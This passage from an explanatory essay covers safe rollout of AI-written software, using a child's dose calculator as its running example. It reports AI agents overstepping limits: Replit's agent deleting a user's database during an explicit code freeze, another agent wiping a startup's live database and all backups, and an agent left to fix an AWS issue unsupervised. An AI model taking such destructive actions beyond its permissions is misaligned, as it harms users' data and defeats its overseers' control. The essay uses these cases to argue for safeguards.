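| 100 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 1.5 |

On one ward, a fault can cause at most 200 wrong doses a day, but rare faults are harder to find in a small group. A fault that affects one dose in 10,000 has a 76 percent chance (0.9999²⁸⁰⁰) of never occurring during a two-week trial on one ward. If nurses notice only one wrong dose in four, the average wait for the first report rises from 50 days to 200.

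Let N be the number of doses a day across the group, e the share that goes through the function, p the share of those that the fault makes wrong, and D the number of days from the first report until someone switches the function off. If k wrong doses occur up to that report, the expected total is

k + e·N·p·D.

A smaller first group reduces only the second term, which for the common fault falls from 1,000 doses per day of delay at full release to 10 on one ward. For the rare fault, that term is two doses per day of delay even at full release, and k averages the same whether the doses come from one ward or a hundred. Waiting 150 days on one ward would therefore do little to protect children from the rare fault. It makes more sense to expand once common faults would have shown up, and to keep watching afterwards.

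The arithmetic holds only if the first ward resembles the others. If another ward weighs children in pounds, a conversion fault could affect every dose there but none on the first ward, however long the trial lasts. A small group also puts little load on the servers, so a fault like Microsoft's might stay hidden until the last stage. The early stages should therefore include a ward with different equipment, and a separate test should simulate full traffic.

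### Permissions, the way back and warning signs

A program can do less harm if it has fewer permissions. The dose function only needs to read a weight and display a number, so the account it runs under should be unable to change the patient record or send an order to the pharmacy. Likewise, the agent that maintains the function can work on a copy of the system and doesn't need a password for the live one. Hall would also require separate authorisation and a recovery rehearsal before any release that changes stored data.

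The team then needs a way to reverse the release, usually called rollback. For the dose function, this means switching off the flag and calculating doses by hand. The nurses have to stay in practice, so the ward might switch the function off for an hour each month. Rollback doesn't undo a dose that a child has swallowed, and it doesn't restore data. To reverse the script that converts stored weights, the team also needs the backup and a list of the records that changed.

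A method for undoing a change can also stop working as the change ages. Office Watch reports that Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change didn't help in November because the faulty change was months old, so engineers had to prepare a new release that restored the earlier code. ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026) quotes an executive explaining that waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they returned. So it's worth rehearsing a return to service with a backlog, such as an hour's worth of doses that nurses recorded on paper.

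To decide when to roll back a release, the team needs warning signs defined in advance. Technical measures such as error rates and response times are a start, but they can look normal while the software is failing its users. Meiklejohn's *Local Reasoning* describes a social app that failed in front of its largest crowd while its health checks kept passing. Coding agents had written the app and its tests, and nobody had read the code.

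A wrong dose wouldn't raise the error rate either, so the ward needs to track something that depends on the doses, such as the number of children at the 1 g cap. If 50 children receive the medicine each day and 2 percent weigh more than 66.7 kg, the ward can expect one child a day at the cap. Five or more would occur by chance on about one day in 300. If a scale showed pounds, the count would soon reach five, because every child above about 30 kg would be at the cap. The senior nurse might then switch the function off before looking for the cause. This check would miss the 25 kg child at the start, whose 820 mg dose is below the cap, unless heavier children used the same scale that day.

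### Faulty code, agents on live systems and bad advice

An "AI-related" failure can mean that a model wrote a faulty program, an agent did something harmful on a live system, or a person acted on a model's bad advice. Each kind of failure needs different precautions.

*LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (Schneier, 2025) relays an account of a model that introduced a bug while reorganising a program. As it moved a block of code from one file to another, it changed the word "break" to "continue". The original code recorded an error and then used "break" to leave the loop. With "continue", the program started the next round of the loop instead, so it repeated the error forever and the system crashed.

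This mistake is easy to miss in review because a moved block normally appears as a long deletion in one file and a long addition in another, so the reviewer has to spot one changed word in familiar-looking text. A tool that compares the two blocks would reveal it at once, as would a test that triggers the error. If neither had caught it, a release to one server would have confined the crash to that server.

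Replit, whose agent builds applications from users' requests, had a failure of the second kind in 2025. By Hall's account, the company acknowledged that its agent had deleted data from a user's application database at a time when development and live data were not separated well enough. Replit restored the data, though the application might have been broken in the meantime. It then separated the development and live databases by default and kept the agent away from live data during development. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes what is evidently the same incident and adds that it happened during an explicit code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything.

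Removing the agent's permission to delete the database would have protected it when the instruction to leave it alone did not. Backups also need to be kept where an agent can't delete them. In April 2026, according to Woodruff, another agent deleted a startup's live database and every volume backup with a single command, in nine seconds. Testing the agents' code more thoroughly wouldn't have prevented either deletion.

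In December 2025, one service at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, failed in one region, and the cause is disputed. According to The Stack, a senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervening. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role. GeekWire quotes the company as saying that this could have caused the same problem with any tool or by hand. Both explanations can be true, since an agent can do damage only with the permissions someone gives it. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems.

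### Amazon in March 2026

A few months later, Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). One of them kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for a meeting about the outages. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, according to excerpts in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). Roytburg writes that the Financial Times saw two versions of the note and that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

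The Financial Times also reported on an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge. According to the summary of that reporting in *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026), Treadwell planned to require more senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

Amazon denies most of this. It says the incidents were unrelated to one another, only one involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and blames its own systems for letting a user's error spread further than it should have. It also says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false.

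The note and the statement disagree partly because they count different things. The note covered several months and any change made with AI assistance, while the statement covers one week and focuses on AI-written code. If an engineer types a command on a model's advice, the change is AI-assisted but contains no AI-written code. Last Week in AWS mocks Amazon for relying on this distinction. The accounts conflict more directly on the approval rule. Amazon may have planned the rule and dropped it before it took effect, which would fit both accounts, but that is a guess.

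Amazon's own account of the incident makes it hard to accept that it was "unrelated to AI." The engineer might have made the same mistake after reading the wiki directly, but a wiki page often shows when it was last edited, and a model's answer may leave that out. Amazon is more convincing when it blames the systems that let the error spread, because limiting how far one change can reach also works when the bad advice comes from a colleague. An engineer can reduce the risk further by asking the tool for its source and checking the source's date before changing a live system.

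### Why it is hard to blame AI code

Ordinary software also fails, and people speculate about the causes of large failures. Woodruff counts seven organisations that had major outages over five days in November 2026. One was the US Federal Aviation Administration, which stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. The agency said a flood of connection attempts had destabilised old network equipment, but the root cause was still under investigation when Woodruff wrote. Woodruff thinks AI code that nobody has read is a growing danger, but concedes that nobody can trace any of these outages to it.

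Early explanations can also change. Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* quotes Microsoft's statement of 13 November that the outage was caused by a network capacity upgrade and was not related to AI or agents. Two days later, the preliminary report gave the July fix as the cause instead.

Even a reliable count of failures that involve AI code would need a comparison. If models write a share s of all changes, and those changes fail r times as often as the others, the share of failures that involve AI code is

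sr / (sr + 1 − s).

The share of failures that involve AI code can be lower at a company whose AI code is more dangerous, because it also depends on how many of the changes models write. If models write 80 percent of the changes and their changes fail as often as people's, 80 percent of failures will involve AI code. If models write half the changes and their changes fail twice as often, the share is 67 percent.

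Rates per change are also hard to interpret. Woodruff cites an analysis by the company Faros AI of about 22,000 developers, in which production incidents per pull request rose by 242.7 percent in teams that used AI heavily. Woodruff also notes that agents' pull requests are often several times the size of a person's, so some of the increase may reflect the larger amount of code in each one. Teams that adopt AI quickly may also take more risks in other ways.

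Many companies can't do this count. In a survey for GitLab (2026), which sells software development tools, 43 percent of respondents couldn't reliably tell AI-generated code from human-written code in their own projects. Often the code is a mix of both. For example, an agent might draft a function, a programmer might change half of it, and six months later another agent might move it to a new file. If that function fails, it is more useful to ask which of the three steps introduced the fault than whether AI wrote it.

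### What teams say about their own practice

Several surveys have asked teams whether they understand the code they release. Stokel-Walker's *AI code causes real world production outages* (2026) reports on one that the research firm Coleman Parkes conducted for Undo, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026) describes another, by the publisher LeadDev. Qodo and GitLab published their own, and ITPro covers one by Sonar. Companies that sell tools for checking, debugging or managing code sponsored all of these surveys.

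| Who paid, and what it sells | Who answered | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Undo, debugging tools | 300 engineering leaders at large US and UK companies | 81% had an AI-linked incident or outage within six months; 35% of AI code goes live before engineers fully understand it |
| CodeRabbit, AI code review | 377 engineers and leaders in the US and Europe | 26% are very confident that they understand AI changes as thoroughly as human ones; 47% say agents review code they wrote themselves |
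| GitLab, development platform | 1,528 developers and technology buyers in six countries | 87% are confident they could tell within a day whether AI code contributed to an incident; 34% of organisations that had an incident could not |
| Qodo, code review | 500 US engineers and leaders | 89% of organisations have had an AI-related incident |
| Sonar, code review | Developers | 96% don't fully trust AI code to work correctly; fewer than half say they review it before committing it |

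Respondents can report their own habits and doubts fairly well. An engineer knows whether an agent reviews its own work and has little reason to exaggerate how often code goes unread. The finding that fewer than half review AI code before committing it is therefore among the more credible results, although some may review it in the pull request instead. Undo's 35 percent is weaker because it relies on managers' estimates of how well other people understood code over a period of months.

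The figures on incidents are weaker still. A large company releases thousands of changes in six months, and one incident is enough for it to count among the 81 percent. The surveys also let respondents decide what makes an incident "linked" or "related" to AI, which could include anything from a fault in generated code to a chatbot's wrong diagnosis. GitLab's respondents were far more confident that they could trace a cause than their record justified. A third of organisations with an incident couldn't say whether AI code had contributed, so some of the yes answers in the other surveys are probably guesses.

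The sponsors' interests don't make the answers false, and GitLab also published results that favour AI, such as the 73 percent who say overall code quality has improved. The surveys are good evidence that many teams release code they haven't fully read or understood, but they can't show how much more often that code fails.

### What to record

A team can avoid much of this guesswork if it saves a few facts with every change, while they are still available.

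| Record | Entry for the dose function |
|---|---|
| Origin | Which parts an agent wrote, which a person edited, and the exact model version |
| Prompt and materials | The request, the ward's record as it stood that day, and any other files or web pages the agent used |
| Tests | The version of the test suite, who or what wrote it, and the results, including failures that someone overruled |
| Review | The names of the people and models that reviewed the change, and their comments |
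| Approvals | Who approved the rule, the program and the release, and which assumptions they accepted |
| Release | When each ward started to use the version, and how to switch it off |

The team should save the finished code and the agent's log along with the prompt, because the same prompt may produce a different program next time. Prompts shouldn't contain patients' names, which could leak from the archive. The team should keep the same records for changes made by people, so that it can compare their failures with the agent's. If somebody changes a setting on a live system on a model's advice, the team should log the advice and its source too.

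For each dose, the running program should also save the number and unit that the nurse entered, the scale used, the result and the program version.

With these records, the pharmacist can trace the cause of the 820 mg dose in March. The log shows 55, entered as kilograms, from a scale that isn't on the ward's list. The saved version of the program gives 820 mg for 55 kg, as the rule requires, and its tests cover that weight. The approval shows who confirmed that every scale on the ward used kilograms, and when. The code needs no repair, and asking the agent to fix it could introduce a new fault. The ward sends the scale back, looks up every other child weighed on it, and has someone check the unit on any new scale before it is used.
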